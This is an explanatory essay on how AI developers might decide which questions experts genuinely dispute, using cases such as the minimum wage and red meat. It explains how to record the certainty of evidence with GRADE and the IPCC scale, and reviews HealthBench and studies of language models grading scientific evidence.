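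Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, proposed a way to weight experts by performance in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) for a series of quantities whose true values the organiser knows and the expert does not. If the expert is well calibrated, 5 per cent of the true values should fall below the low estimate, 45 per cent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 per cent above the high estimate. Write p₁ to p₄ for these expected shares, s₁ to s₄ for the shares that actually occur, and N for the number of questions. Cooke calculates

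D = 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and scores the expert by the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a D at least this large by chance, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Take a test of 20 questions in which the misses fall equally above and below. An expert whose ranges miss the truth twice scores 1, which is perfect. With six misses the score drops to about 0.10, and with ten misses to about 0.0001. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, and experts below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

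Weighting experts by their results on test questions has a clear advantage over the panel's weights, because it rewards demonstrated judgment instead of self-assurance. The hard part is finding test questions that resemble the disputed one. An organiser can test a labour economist on next month's employment figures, but no published figure gives the true effect of a minimum wage, and skill at forecasting may not carry over to judging causes.

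### Naming the source of the disagreement

A model needs more than a count of 13 to 12 to decide what to say about the dispute. The panellists' comments are more useful, and they suggest different sources of disagreement.

Some economists lacked relevant data. In 2015, they responded to the statement that gradually raising the minimum wage to $15 by 2020 would leave the employment rate of low-wage workers "substantially lower". According to the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*, 26 per cent agreed and 24 per cent disagreed. Chicago Booth put the uncertain share at nearly 40 per cent. Eric Maskin commented that the increase was so big that earlier studies might not reveal much, and Larry Samuelson commented that existing estimates held only for small changes. Wage rises of that size have since supplied some of the missing data, but new data can also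 bring new disputes, as the studies of California's fast-food wage show.

Other economists disagreed mainly about words. In the 2013 poll, David Cutler expected it to become a bit harder to find work but hesitated over "noticeably", and Richard Schmalensee thought there would surely be some effect but that "noticeably" was a stretch. Joseph Altonji also expected a small negative effect. Three economists with almost the same view of the facts could have given different answers. Since September 2022 the pollsters have used only two words for the size of an effect. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page defines an effect as "measurable" if its direction is clear, and "substantial" if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. In an Ohio survey, *Minimum Wage*, Jonathan Andreas of Bluffton University objected that a statement about "unemployment" should have been about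 employment, because unemployment also rises when more people start looking for work.

Differences in wording may also explain part of the wide spread between surveys. The Cato Institute, which opposes the increase, cites a later poll in which 50 per cent agreed that a $15 minimum would lower employment for low-wage workers. The Employment Policies Institute (2022), another opponent, reports that 75 per cent of the economists it surveyed expected a negative effect on workers under 20. Both figures are well above the 26 per cent of 2015, but nobody can say how much of the difference reflects a change of opinion, because the later statements dropped "substantially" or asked about teenagers, and the surveys also differed in date or in whom they asked.

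Value judgments can also be mistaken for factual ones. The 2013 poll had a second statement, that the costs of a $9 minimum wage were small enough, compared with the benefits to workers, to make it a desirable policy. 47 per cent agreed and 11 per cent disagreed, or about 18 economists against 4. Thirteen economists had expected finding work to become noticeably harder, so at least nine of them did not reject the policy. Austan Goolsbee remarked that the answer depends on one's "social welfare function", the weight one gives to different people's gains and losses. A model that reported the second result as evidence about jobs would be presenting a value judgment as a finding.

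The choice of method is the source of disagreement that is hardest to see from outside, because each team normally reports only its own analysis. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 (slightly less likely) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs explained much of the spread.

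In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced more than 1,200 estimates. About 58 per cent did not differ significantly from zero, 25 per cent were significantly negative and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify in the teams' analyses, but these decisions left over 95 per cent of the variation in the results unexplained.

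The two exercises call for different answers from a model. Most of the referee teams found an effect in the same direction, so that dataset favors that direction, though the size of the effect is in real doubt. The immigration teams disagreed even about the direction. In each exercise, all the teams had the same data, so "we need more data" would be a poor description of the problem.

In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the immigration experiment and found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for social programmes, while teams who opposed it tended to report more negative ones. The original analysis had found that prior beliefs had little influence. If the later result holds, expert surveys and research findings can both reflect some of the bias that a developer is trying to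 keep out of the raters' votes.

### Why disagreement among raters is a poor guide

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides evidence against treating every question on which raters split as contested, though doing so would be much cheaper than consulting experts. HealthBench is a collection of medical conversations that OpenAI published for testing language models. It includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI's response met a particular criterion. In 22.5 per cent of cases, physicians who judged the same response against the same criterion disagreed.

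Groups of physicians had separately labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Reducible uncertainty means the prompt is ambiguous or leaves out a needed detail. Irreducible uncertainty means medicine itself has no clear answer, which is the closest match to a contested question. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these labels with disagreement across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds relative to no uncertainty |
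|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, and genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Suppose a developer had used split votes to find the contested questions in this set. The developer would have flagged about 1,640 cases, of which 19 per cent had only irreducible uncertainty. A random draw would have done better, at 28 per cent. The developer would also have missed 87 per cent of the cases with only irreducible uncertainty. (Some cases in the bottom row may contain both kinds, so these figures are approximate.)

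One likely reason is that the physicians were judging responses rather than the medicine. Two doctors who disagree about a treatment can still agree that a response explained the disagreement well. Physicians may therefore disagree about uncertain medicine without their ratings showing it. The test is also limited, because only two physicians gave a judgment in 94 per cent of the cases, and the uncertainty labels explained about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest remains unexplained, and a model using features such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion predicted it only slightly better than chance.

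When raters disagree, a developer should first check whether the prompt is missing something and, if so, add it. Agreement among raters does not show that a question is settled, since raters who share a prior belief about the minimum wage will agree about it without knowing any of the research.

### A procedure for classing a question

These pieces fit together into a procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

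1. Write the question so that it has one answer. Name the group, the size of the change, the outcome and the period. Put words such as "should" and "worth it" into a separate question about values.
2. Ask people who have published on that narrow question for their answers and their reasons, then put the same wording to a broader panel. Record how many people were approached and how many replied.
3. Take the best argument for each position to specialists who reject it. Ask whether they consider it serious, and what finding would defeat it. Then check whether anyone has already made that finding, and who funded the people who still hold the position.
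4. Class the question as settled if nearly all the specialists agree and the others have no argument left that their opponents take seriously. Class it as leaning if a clear majority agrees but such an argument remains, and as contested if there is no clear majority.
5. Ask what would end the disagreement. If the answer is a study that nobody has run, the source is missing data. If people with the same data would still disagree, look at their methods. If the dispute would disappear once they agreed on a word, it is about definitions, and if it would survive agreement on every fact, it is about values.
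6. Date the decision and state what would reopen it.

The vague terms in the fourth step need numbers. A developer might read "nearly all" as nine in ten and "a clear majority" as two in three, but these thresholds are conventions, and no experiment has shown that they produce better answers than others. A headcount should not override the third step. A question should not be classed as settled if even one specialist in twenty has an unanswered argument, but it can be classed as settled despite a whole institute of dissenters if their argument has failed. Near-unanimity also calls for caution when the evidence is thin, because the experts may be repeating one another, which is one reason to grade the certainty of the evidence separately from the opinions.

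Each claim has to be classified separately, because a topic such as the minimum wage contains several kinds of question. Whether most published American estimates of its effect on employment are negative is settled, because anyone can count them. Experts disagreed in 2013 about whether a rise to $9 would make work noticeably harder to find, partly over the meaning of "noticeably" and partly over which studies to trust. The effect of a rise to $15 by 2020 was also contested, because experts lacked data on so large an increase. Whether either increase was desirable is a question of values.

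For smoking and lung cancer, the third step largely determines the classification. Around 1955 the question would probably have counted as leaning, because Fisher's argument had not yet been refuted. By the mid-1960s it would have counted as settled, regardless of what Little and his employers were saying. If a developer classes a settled question as contested, training rewards the model for repeating doubts that have been resolved by evidence, and the reader gets false balance. With the opposite mistake, training suppresses a position that may turn out to be right.

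### Who should decide

Somebody has to choose the specialists, judge which arguments are still serious and sign the decision. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) discusses institutions that could do related work. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Adjudication bodies would rule on statements that people challenged, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. The industry might set up these bodies, or governments might do so by law.

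On a contested question, an adjudicator, like a grader, could limit itself to ruling on claims about the state of the evidence, such as "economists agree there are no job losses". The adjudicator would then have less power, but it must still decide which questions are settled, which is where the objections to a central arbiter are strongest.

Evans and colleagues raise two of these objections themselves. Political interests might capture the arbiter and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even an honest arbiter might entrench beliefs, because every mechanism for judging truth makes mistakes and an official ruling is hard to undo. The tobacco companies spent heavily for decades to keep one question open in the public mind. If a single ruling decided what widely used AI models were rewarded for saying about it, such a company would have strong reason to try to influence the ruling, and so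 would a government that wanted an awkward question closed. Petrovic's complaint about Hand also applies here, since a body that decides what is reasonable must explain why it has the authority to do so.

To reduce these risks, Evans and colleagues suggest that the rules should target egregious untruths rather than enforce conformity, that AI systems should remain free to propose alternative theories, and that adjudicators should not be strongly bound by their earlier rulings. The last suggestion means that each decision about whether experts disagree on a question should have an expiry date. This matters because a model keeps giving the answer it was rewarded for until someone retrains it.

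Several independent panels would be harder to capture than one, but the developer would need a rule for when they disagree. If any one panel can declare a question contested, a company can create doubt by winning over just one of them. Requiring a majority means a sound minority argument can lose because few people have studied it. A compromise would be to let any panel reopen a question by submitting an argument that the others must answer in public. Fisher's hypothesis would have met that requirement in 1955. By 1965, a panel that put it forward would have had to name a factor at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

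Someone has to decide which questions experts disagree on. If no outside body does, the developer's staff do it when they write instructions for raters, usually without publishing their reasons. If the instructions don't address it, each rater decides alone, and the reward model learns the average of their decisions.

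## Recording the state of the evidence

Once a panel has classified a question as contested, someone has to write down what the studies found, so that raters who have never read them can check an answer. This evidence record should state how certain the evidence is separately from how many experts hold each position. Nine in ten specialists might agree because a dozen large trials gave the same result, or because they all learned the subject from the same two small trials. A model given only the number of experts on each side would sound equally confident in both cases. Experts can also disagree when the evidence is good, for instance when they accept the same estimate of a drug's benefit but differ over whether that benefit justifies the side effects.

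Medicine and climate science each have an established scale for certainty, and a record can borrow from both.

### GRADE, from study design to final rating

Medical reviewers commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* defines certainty as the reviewers' confidence that an estimated effect represents the true one. Reviewers rate the whole body of studies separately for each outcome, so the certainty of the evidence on a diet can be moderate for weight loss and very low for strokes.

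In *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the certainty rating starts high for randomised trials and low for observational studies. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In an observational study, people choose for themselves, and those who eat little meat may also smoke less and exercise more. Researchers may then mistake the effect of those other habits for an effect of the diet, a problem called confounding.

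*GRADEing outcomes step-by-step*, the help page for the GRADE software package GRADEpro, tells reviewers to start the rating for observational evidence at high instead of low when they use ROBINS-I, a tool that compares each observational study with an ideal trial. They then lower the rating for confounding, which usually brings it back to low.

Reviewers next look for reasons to lower the rating:

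- risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as losing track of many participants
- imprecision: too little data to tell a large effect from none
- inconsistency: results that differ between studies for no known reason
- indirectness: studies of other people, doses or outcomes than the question asks about
- publication bias: signs that disappointing results never reached print

A serious concern lowers the certainty rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two, according to *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews.

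Reviewers can raise the rating for three reasons, which apply mostly to observational studies. The first is a large effect. The second is a dose-response gradient, in which more exposure goes with more disease. The third is remaining confounding that would have hidden the effect, as when the patients who took a drug were sicker at the start and still did better.

The size of an effect matters because, as Cornfield argued about smoking, a hidden factor could explain a large effect only if it were much more common in one group than in the other. A much smaller imbalance can explain a small effect. If half of heavy meat eaters and 30 per cent of light meat eaters smoke, and smoking multiplies the risk of some disease by 2.5, then heavy meat eaters will have about 1.2 times (1.75/1.45) the risk of light ones even if meat has no effect. Researchers adjust for smoking, but the same arithmetic applies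 to any habit that they measure badly or not at all.

*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (2026) sets out what each final level means and the wording that matches it.

| Final level | The true effect | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | lies close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
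| Low | may be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | is likely to be substantially different | "very uncertain" |

These phrases help a grader spot overstatement. An answer that uses "reduces" when the evidence is rated low has overstated it by two levels. The record should also list the steps that led to the rating. Trials with serious bias and serious imprecision are rated low, and so are sound observational studies that reviewers had no reason to upgrade or downgrade. More trials could raise the first rating, but more observational studies of the same kind would not raise the second.

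The record also has to include the claim that the rating applies to. If a treatment's estimated effect lies in a narrow range around zero, reviewers can have little confidence that it works but high confidence that any effect is small. A rater who sees only "low certainty" can't tell which of these claims the reviewers rated.

### The IPCC's scale

Climate scientists cannot run randomised trials on the climate, and they rely on theory and computer models as well as observations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore uses another scale. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask author teams to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement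 as low, medium or high. In *Annex A* (2017), the IPCC describes agreement as the level of concurrence in the literature on a finding, so rating it is closer to reviewing published conclusions than to polling experts.

The team then combines its ratings of evidence and agreement into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could give the same combination different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings without a confidence level. If the evidence is overwhelming, the team may state the finding as a fact.

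Probabilities have a separate vocabulary, in which "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, and "about as likely as not" between 33 and 66 per cent. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, a mistake that a model trained to sound balanced could easily make. They also warn against reading confidence as a probability. Every key finding needs a "traceable account", a description of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

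GRADE can rate the evidence for a particular effect size and give a reason for each downgrade, so a critic can dispute one downgrade and accept the others. The IPCC's confidence levels don't have separate steps like these. But GRADE has no category for disputes about interpretation. Its "inconsistency" covers studies with different results, and researchers who accept the same results may still disagree about what caused them. On the IPCC's scale, a team could record such a dispute as "robust evidence, low agreement". The team could also give weight to theory and mechanisms, and state the probability of an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

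GRADE and the IPCC's method would describe the evidence on the minimum wage differently. The American studies compare places with different minimum wages, which were not assigned at random. Under GRADE, they would start as low-certainty evidence, and the typical effect is too close to zero to raise that rating. The record would read that a higher minimum wage "may" reduce employment slightly, and it might read the same after three weak studies. An IPCC team could report robust evidence, because there are 72 studies, but low agreement about low-paid workers as a whole. A reader would then know that another study of the same kind is unlikely to settle the question.

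Agreement already contributes to confidence on the IPCC's scale, so a model trained on both a "high confidence" rating and a survey showing that most experts agree may count the same agreement twice. A developer could avoid this by recording a GRADE rating with its steps, the agreement in the literature, and the expert distribution as three separate entries. The people filling in these entries could follow the advice of Mastrandrea and colleagues and each write down an assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

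### Red and processed meat

In October 2019, a panel of 14 people from seven countries recommended that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did. Most dietary guidelines advised eating less. The panel's report, *Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption* (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2019), came from the NutriRECS consortium. Using GRADE, the panel rated its recommendation as weak and the evidence as low-certainty. It drew on four systematic reviews of health effects and a fifth on how people feel about eating meat, and considered the effects of an adult eating three fewer servings a week.

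Twelve randomised trials with 54,000 participants suggested that unprocessed red meat has little or no effect on heart disease, diabetes or cancer. This is weak evidence of safety, because the groups ate similar amounts of meat. In the Women's Health Initiative, one of the largest trials of diet, women on the low-fat diet cut their red meat by only 20 per cent, according to *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* (2018). No trial had groups whose intake of processed meat differed by even one serving a week.

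The cohort studies, which follow people for years without changing their diets, were far larger. For unprocessed meat, Johnston and colleagues drew on 23 cohorts with 1.4 million participants for heart disease or diabetes, and 17 cohorts with 2.2 million for cancer. They also used 70 cohorts that compared dietary patterns with more or less meat. The table gives the estimated number of cases or deaths avoided per 1,000 people, with the range of uncertainty and the GRADE rating.

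| Outcome | Three fewer servings of unprocessed red meat | Three fewer servings of processed meat | Dietary pattern with less meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular deaths, 10.8 years | 4 (4 to 5), very low | 4 (1 to 7), very low | 6 (2 to 9), very low |
| Type 2 diabetes, 10.8 years | 6 (4 to 7), low | 12 (9 to 16), very low | 14 (8 to 18), very low |
| Cancer deaths, lifetime | 7 (6 to 9), low | 8 (6 to 12), low | 12 (4 to 18), very low |

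The ranges for diabetes and cancer are narrow, although the certainty is rated low. The ranges reflect only random error, which shrinks as more people take part. The certainty ratings also reflect confounding, which a larger sample does not reduce, so citing "1.4 million participants" as proof of reliability would be a mistake.

A record-keeper also has to check each source for internal contradictions. The guideline's text lists cardiovascular death among the outcomes for which unprocessed meat made no statistically significant difference, but its table gives a range of 4 to 5 fewer deaths, which excludes zero. The journal has since corrected the article, according to its PubMed entry, *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* (2019), so the record-keeper should note which version they used.

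Johnston and colleagues call these effects very small. If meat is the cause, seven fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 people means that about 143 people would have to change their diet for life to prevent one death. Across a million people, it would mean 7,000 fewer deaths. The panel judged the effects from the individual's point of view, and a health ministry might not call the same number small. The vote, 11 to 3 for both kinds of meat, also depended on the panel's view that most people would not give up meat for so small a benefit, so it would be wrong to record it as expert opinion on whether meat causes harm.

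Much of this did not reach the public. The journal announced in its press release that there was "No need to reduce red or processed meat consumption for good health", as the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle reported in *Eat as much meat as you like?* (2019). This wording made low certainty that meat does harm look like certainty that it does not.

### The dispute over method

Critics objected that GRADE undervalues long-term observational studies. Nobody can assign thousands of people to eat steak or avoid it for thirty years. If only randomised trials start with a high rating, nearly every claim about diet and chronic disease will end with a low one, whether it rests on a single modest cohort or on 23 cohorts with over a million people.

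Johnston and colleagues had defended their choice in the guideline itself. They wrote that some confounding always remains after adjustment, so observational studies give only low or very low certainty about causes unless they show a large effect or a compelling dose-response gradient. They cited earlier advice to eat less fat as an example of how strong recommendations based on such evidence can mislead. They also accepted that better evidence may be impossible to obtain.

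The difficulty of running trials explains why the certainty is low but does not raise it, so the panel seems right on this point. The critics have a stronger case on one step, raising the rating for a dose-response gradient. *Intake of Unprocessed and Processed Meat and the Association with Cardiovascular Disease* (2021), an overview of systematic reviews, reports moderate evidence linking unprocessed red meat to stroke, and processed meat to stroke and coronary heart disease. It bases this on two reviews that found a dose-response association, one of them by Zeraatkar, the guideline's second author. A third review compared only high with low intake, and its evidence for stroke was rated low. Much of the disagreement over these outcomes is therefore about whether to raise the rating by one level.

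The panel refused to raise it because studies of meat intake showed weaker associations than studies of whole dietary patterns, where meat is one component among many. Johnston and colleagues expected the opposite if meat itself caused disease, so they concluded that meat was unlikely to be a cause. This test is not very convincing. In five of the six comparisons that the table allows, the ranges for meat and for dietary patterns overlap. A pattern could also do more harm than meat alone because it contains other harmful foods, and Johnston and colleagues concede that meat might still have a very small effect. But a dose-response gradient can also arise from confounding, if people who eat more meat also tend to smoke more.

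Later publications have not resolved the disagreement. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes processed meat as carcinogenic and red meat as probably carcinogenic, and *The 2018 Revision of Italian Dietary Guidelines* used those classes to justify a limit of one 100-gram portion of red meat a week. The agency's classes describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Classing processed meat as carcinogenic is therefore compatible with a very small effect, but not with the panel's low certainty about causation.

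Meinilä and Virtanen (2024) graded the evidence for the 2023 Nordic recommendations in *Meat and meat products*, using World Cancer Research Fund criteria instead of GRADE. They found that the available systematic reviews were, on average, of critically low quality. *Red Meat Consumption and Hypertension* (2025) listed the national guidelines of the United States, Canada and Mexico among those that recommended limiting red and processed meat. *Considering the nutritional benefits and health implications of red meat*, also published in 2025, repeated the opposing argument that the certainty of the evidence is low to very low and the absolute risks are small.

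The sample record below gives the panel's rating of "low certainty", its critics' rating of "moderate", and the rule that accounts for the difference. Recording only one rating would favor the side that gave it. The layout follows GRADE's summary-of-findings tables. According to HIFA (2025), in *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE*, these tables give relative and absolute effects with a certainty rating for each outcome.

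| Entry | Sample record |
|---|---|
| Question | Does eating three fewer servings of unprocessed red meat a week lower an adult's risk of cardiovascular disease? |
| Date | October 2026 |
| Trials | Little or no effect. The groups differed little in how much meat they ate. |
| Cohort studies | 1 to 6 fewer events per 1,000 people over 10.8 years, a range that includes diabetes |
| Certainty | Low to very low (Johnston and colleagues); moderate for stroke if the dose-response gradient counts (*Intake of Unprocessed and Processed Meat*) |
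| Dispute over method | Whether a dose-response gradient in cohort studies should raise certainty when confounding could produce it, and whether GRADE suits questions that long trials cannot answer |
| Agreement in the literature | Higher on the association than on its cause |
| Expert positions | Many guidelines advise limiting red meat; one panel voted 11 to 3 against advising a reduction. These are recommendations, not a survey of beliefs about causes. |
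| Questions of value | Whether so small a reduction justifies a change of diet; the environment; animal welfare |
| What would change the record | A trial with a large, lasting difference in meat intake, or a shared rule on dose-response |

A rater with this record could mark down both "red meat is proven to cause heart disease" and "there is no need to eat less red meat" for overstating the evidence, without having an opinion on whether red meat is harmful.

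### Can models prepare the records?

Johnston and colleagues needed five systematic reviews to grade the evidence for one pair of recommendations. A developer with thousands of contested questions would want a model to do some of this work. Four studies from 2026 tested models on parts of it, and the models did better at gathering material than at grading it.

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, examined physicists' decades-long debate over what makes some materials superconduct at unusually high temperatures. They took the most cited tenth of about 180,000 papers on superconductivity and listed nine candidate mechanisms with help from a topic-sorting program and specialists. A small OpenAI model scored how strongly each paper supported each mechanism, from 0 to 5, and found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers. The resulting map looked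 sensible to specialists. On the map, support for the classic explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal pair up the electrons, gave way to several competing explanations after the discovery of copper-based superconductors in the 1980s.

Cheng and colleagues tested the map's stability on 50 papers by varying the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the output and the model. The scores changed little, and the largest changes were between models, but all the models came from OpenAI. A stable score can still be wrong, and the researchers did not compare the map with an independent survey of physicists. They also say that the method does not fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretations, or supportive citations from critical ones. Starting from the most cited papers may leave out minority positions before the scoring begins.

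They also tried weighting the papers by influence and method, multiplying each score by the paper's citations and by the average of exp(−0.05 · age) over the techniques it used, where age is the years since a technique was introduced. A technique 20 years older than another therefore counts 37 per cent as much, even if it gives more decisive results. The weighting changed the apparent support for several mechanisms. Popularity and novelty are poor substitutes for the reasons in GRADE, so the method is better for drafting a list of positions than for filling in the certainty entry.

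In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models check individual claims against the literature. They collected 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. The databases supported 403 of the claims and refuted 315. A model could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain".

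Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts on about 55 per cent of the 406 claims from two of the biology databases when it had no papers to read, and on 52 per cent after reading five retrieved abstracts. The abstracts also made it less cautious, as its "uncertain" answers fell from about a quarter of the claims to about a ninth, while its wrong verdicts rose from about 19 to 36 per cent. Ai and colleagues found that the model refuted too many claims because it treated a failure to find support as evidence against the claim, a mistake similar to the one in the press release about meat.

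Their own system, ProClaim, keeps a file outside the model's working text that lists each relevant fact, its source, and whether the fact supports or refutes the claim. This file is already close to an evidence record. The model reads it to decide what to search for next, and a separate judge decides when the evidence is sufficient. ProClaim agreed with the experts on 78 to 80 per cent of claims in the same two databases, and on about 72 per cent of all 718. It did worst in nuclear physics, at 52 per cent, though the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex scored only about 20 per cent there. However, every claim in the test had a settled answer, and "uncertain" never counted as correct, so the results are little evidence of whether ProClaim would recognise a contested question.

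Grading the strength of evidence looks harder. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to rate the evidence for medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Among the models that gave usable answers, the median accuracy was 22.2 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Giving the models eight worked examples did not help. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activations reached a median accuracy of 47.0 per cent, which suggests that the models contained information about evidence strength that their ratings did not reflect.

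That information was shallow. A classifier that used only the words of the claims did better than the ones that used activations. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation classifiers on two grading frameworks and tested them on a third, they performed at chance. Their score of 47.0 per cent was also lower than the 48.5 per cent a program would have scored by always answering "low", the grade of 1,501 of the 3,093 claims in the test set. The classifiers did rank claims better than chance, which a constant answer cannot do.

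The poor stated grades don't show that models can't apply GRADE. The models were given only a one-sentence claim, without the studies behind it. Most of the reference grades came from an automatic ranking of single trials by rigour, whereas GRADE rates a whole body of evidence. Tayebi Arasteh tested no frontier model. The result is still a good reason not to ask a model for a grade from memory. A developer could instead give it the studies and ask for each GRADE step separately, with a supporting passage, but this study did not test that.

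*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) did supply models with the evidence. Its benchmark has 96,000 training cases from drug experiments on cancer cells, gene-editing screens and studies of human genetics. In each case, a model reads up to 16 experimental results of varying relevance, then states the probability that a hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a further experiment that the model does not see.

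Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones, but the probabilities were poor. Igoe and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis was true, 0 if it was false). Half the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that. Both models' probabilities tended to be too low.

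The researchers also measured how far each new result moved a model's belief. A move from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by four. If the results behind such moves in fact only doubled the odds, the model should have stopped at 67 per cent. The untrained models generally moved too far, and the order of the results affected their conclusions. They also gave too much weight to broad summaries that were only indirectly related to the hypothesis, a problem that GRADE's indirectness step would catch.

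Igoe and colleagues improved a smaller open model considerably by rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when a speaker reports what he believes. The best version lowered the Brier score to 0.177. When they trained this version on two of the fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 26 and 70 per cent of its performance. Its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

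Like Fein and colleagues' correction for hedging, this training depends on questions with known answers. Even if the sense of scale carried over to contested questions, a developer would still need specialists to judge which studies bear on each one. But the developer can catch some errors without known answers by having the model draft the same record again with the studies in a different order, and again with half of them removed. Reordering the studies should not change the certainty rating. Removing half of them may lower it, but a loss of supporting studies should not turn "may reduce" into "does not reduce".

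## Writing criteria for an accurate summary

A rater with an evidence record can tell when an answer overstates the findings, but two raters with the same record may still score that answer differently. For example, one may care most that it left out the trials, and the other only about its tone. Grading criteria leave raters less room to differ because the developer decides in advance what earns points and how many.

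### Marking the report, not the conclusion

Suppose a developer bases a criterion on the red-meat research and writes "The answer recognises that red meat harms the heart." A rater who doubts this would have to go against his own opinion to award the points. The developer could instead write "The answer reports that people who ate less red meat had slightly less cardiovascular disease in studies that followed them for years." The same rater could award these points without changing his opinion, because the studies found this association whether or not red meat caused it.

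Each criterion should cover a single point. If one criterion covers both the size of an effect and how certain it is, the rater has to decide how much credit to give an answer that states only the size. Vague wording also leaves too much to the rater. If a criterion requires "adequate" attention to the trials, the rater decides what is adequate, and their prior belief about the question again influences the score.

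A developer can check draft criteria by having raters with opposite views use them to score the same answers. If the two groups score a criterion differently, either its wording or the record it is based on needs work.

### How HealthBench works

Medicine has one of the largest public examples of marking by criteria. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *HealthBench*, had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. The result was 48,562 criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. A criterion might award points for telling the user to seek emergency care, or deduct them for giving a dangerous dose. A language model then reads a response and decides which criteria it meets. The score is

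points for all the criteria met / total positive points available

A response that earns 12 of 20 available points, and also makes an error worth −5, therefore scores 7/20, or 35 per cent.

One of HealthBench's seven themes, responding under uncertainty, contains the groups of prompts that Borgohain and Mariathas later compared. The physicians looked for different behaviour in each group. If the user has left out a detail that matters, the response should ask for it. If medicine has no clear answer, the response should express doubt. If there is no real uncertainty, it should answer without needless hedging, so a model that hedged everything would lose points on this group. These conversations mostly test advice to one person, though, and a summary of a disputed literature must do more than say correctly that the answer is unclear.

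Arora and colleagues compared the model grader with physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.71 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, and it beat the average physician on five of the seven themes. It is therefore about as reliable a grader as a doctor, but that is a modest standard because doctors disagreed with each other in more than a fifth of cases. The researchers did not test the grader on the thousands of criteria that physicians had written for single conversations.

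The analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas offers mildly encouraging evidence that criteria restrain a rater's own opinions. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, the criterion explained 15.8 per cent, and the other 81.8 per cent was specific to the case. Value-laden wording in the criteria accounted for 1.2 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so loose wording may matter less than one would expect. Physicians disagreed most about responses of middling quality, although part of that pattern is mechanical. This evidence is limited because few physicians will have held views about these responses as strong as an economist's views about the minimum wage.

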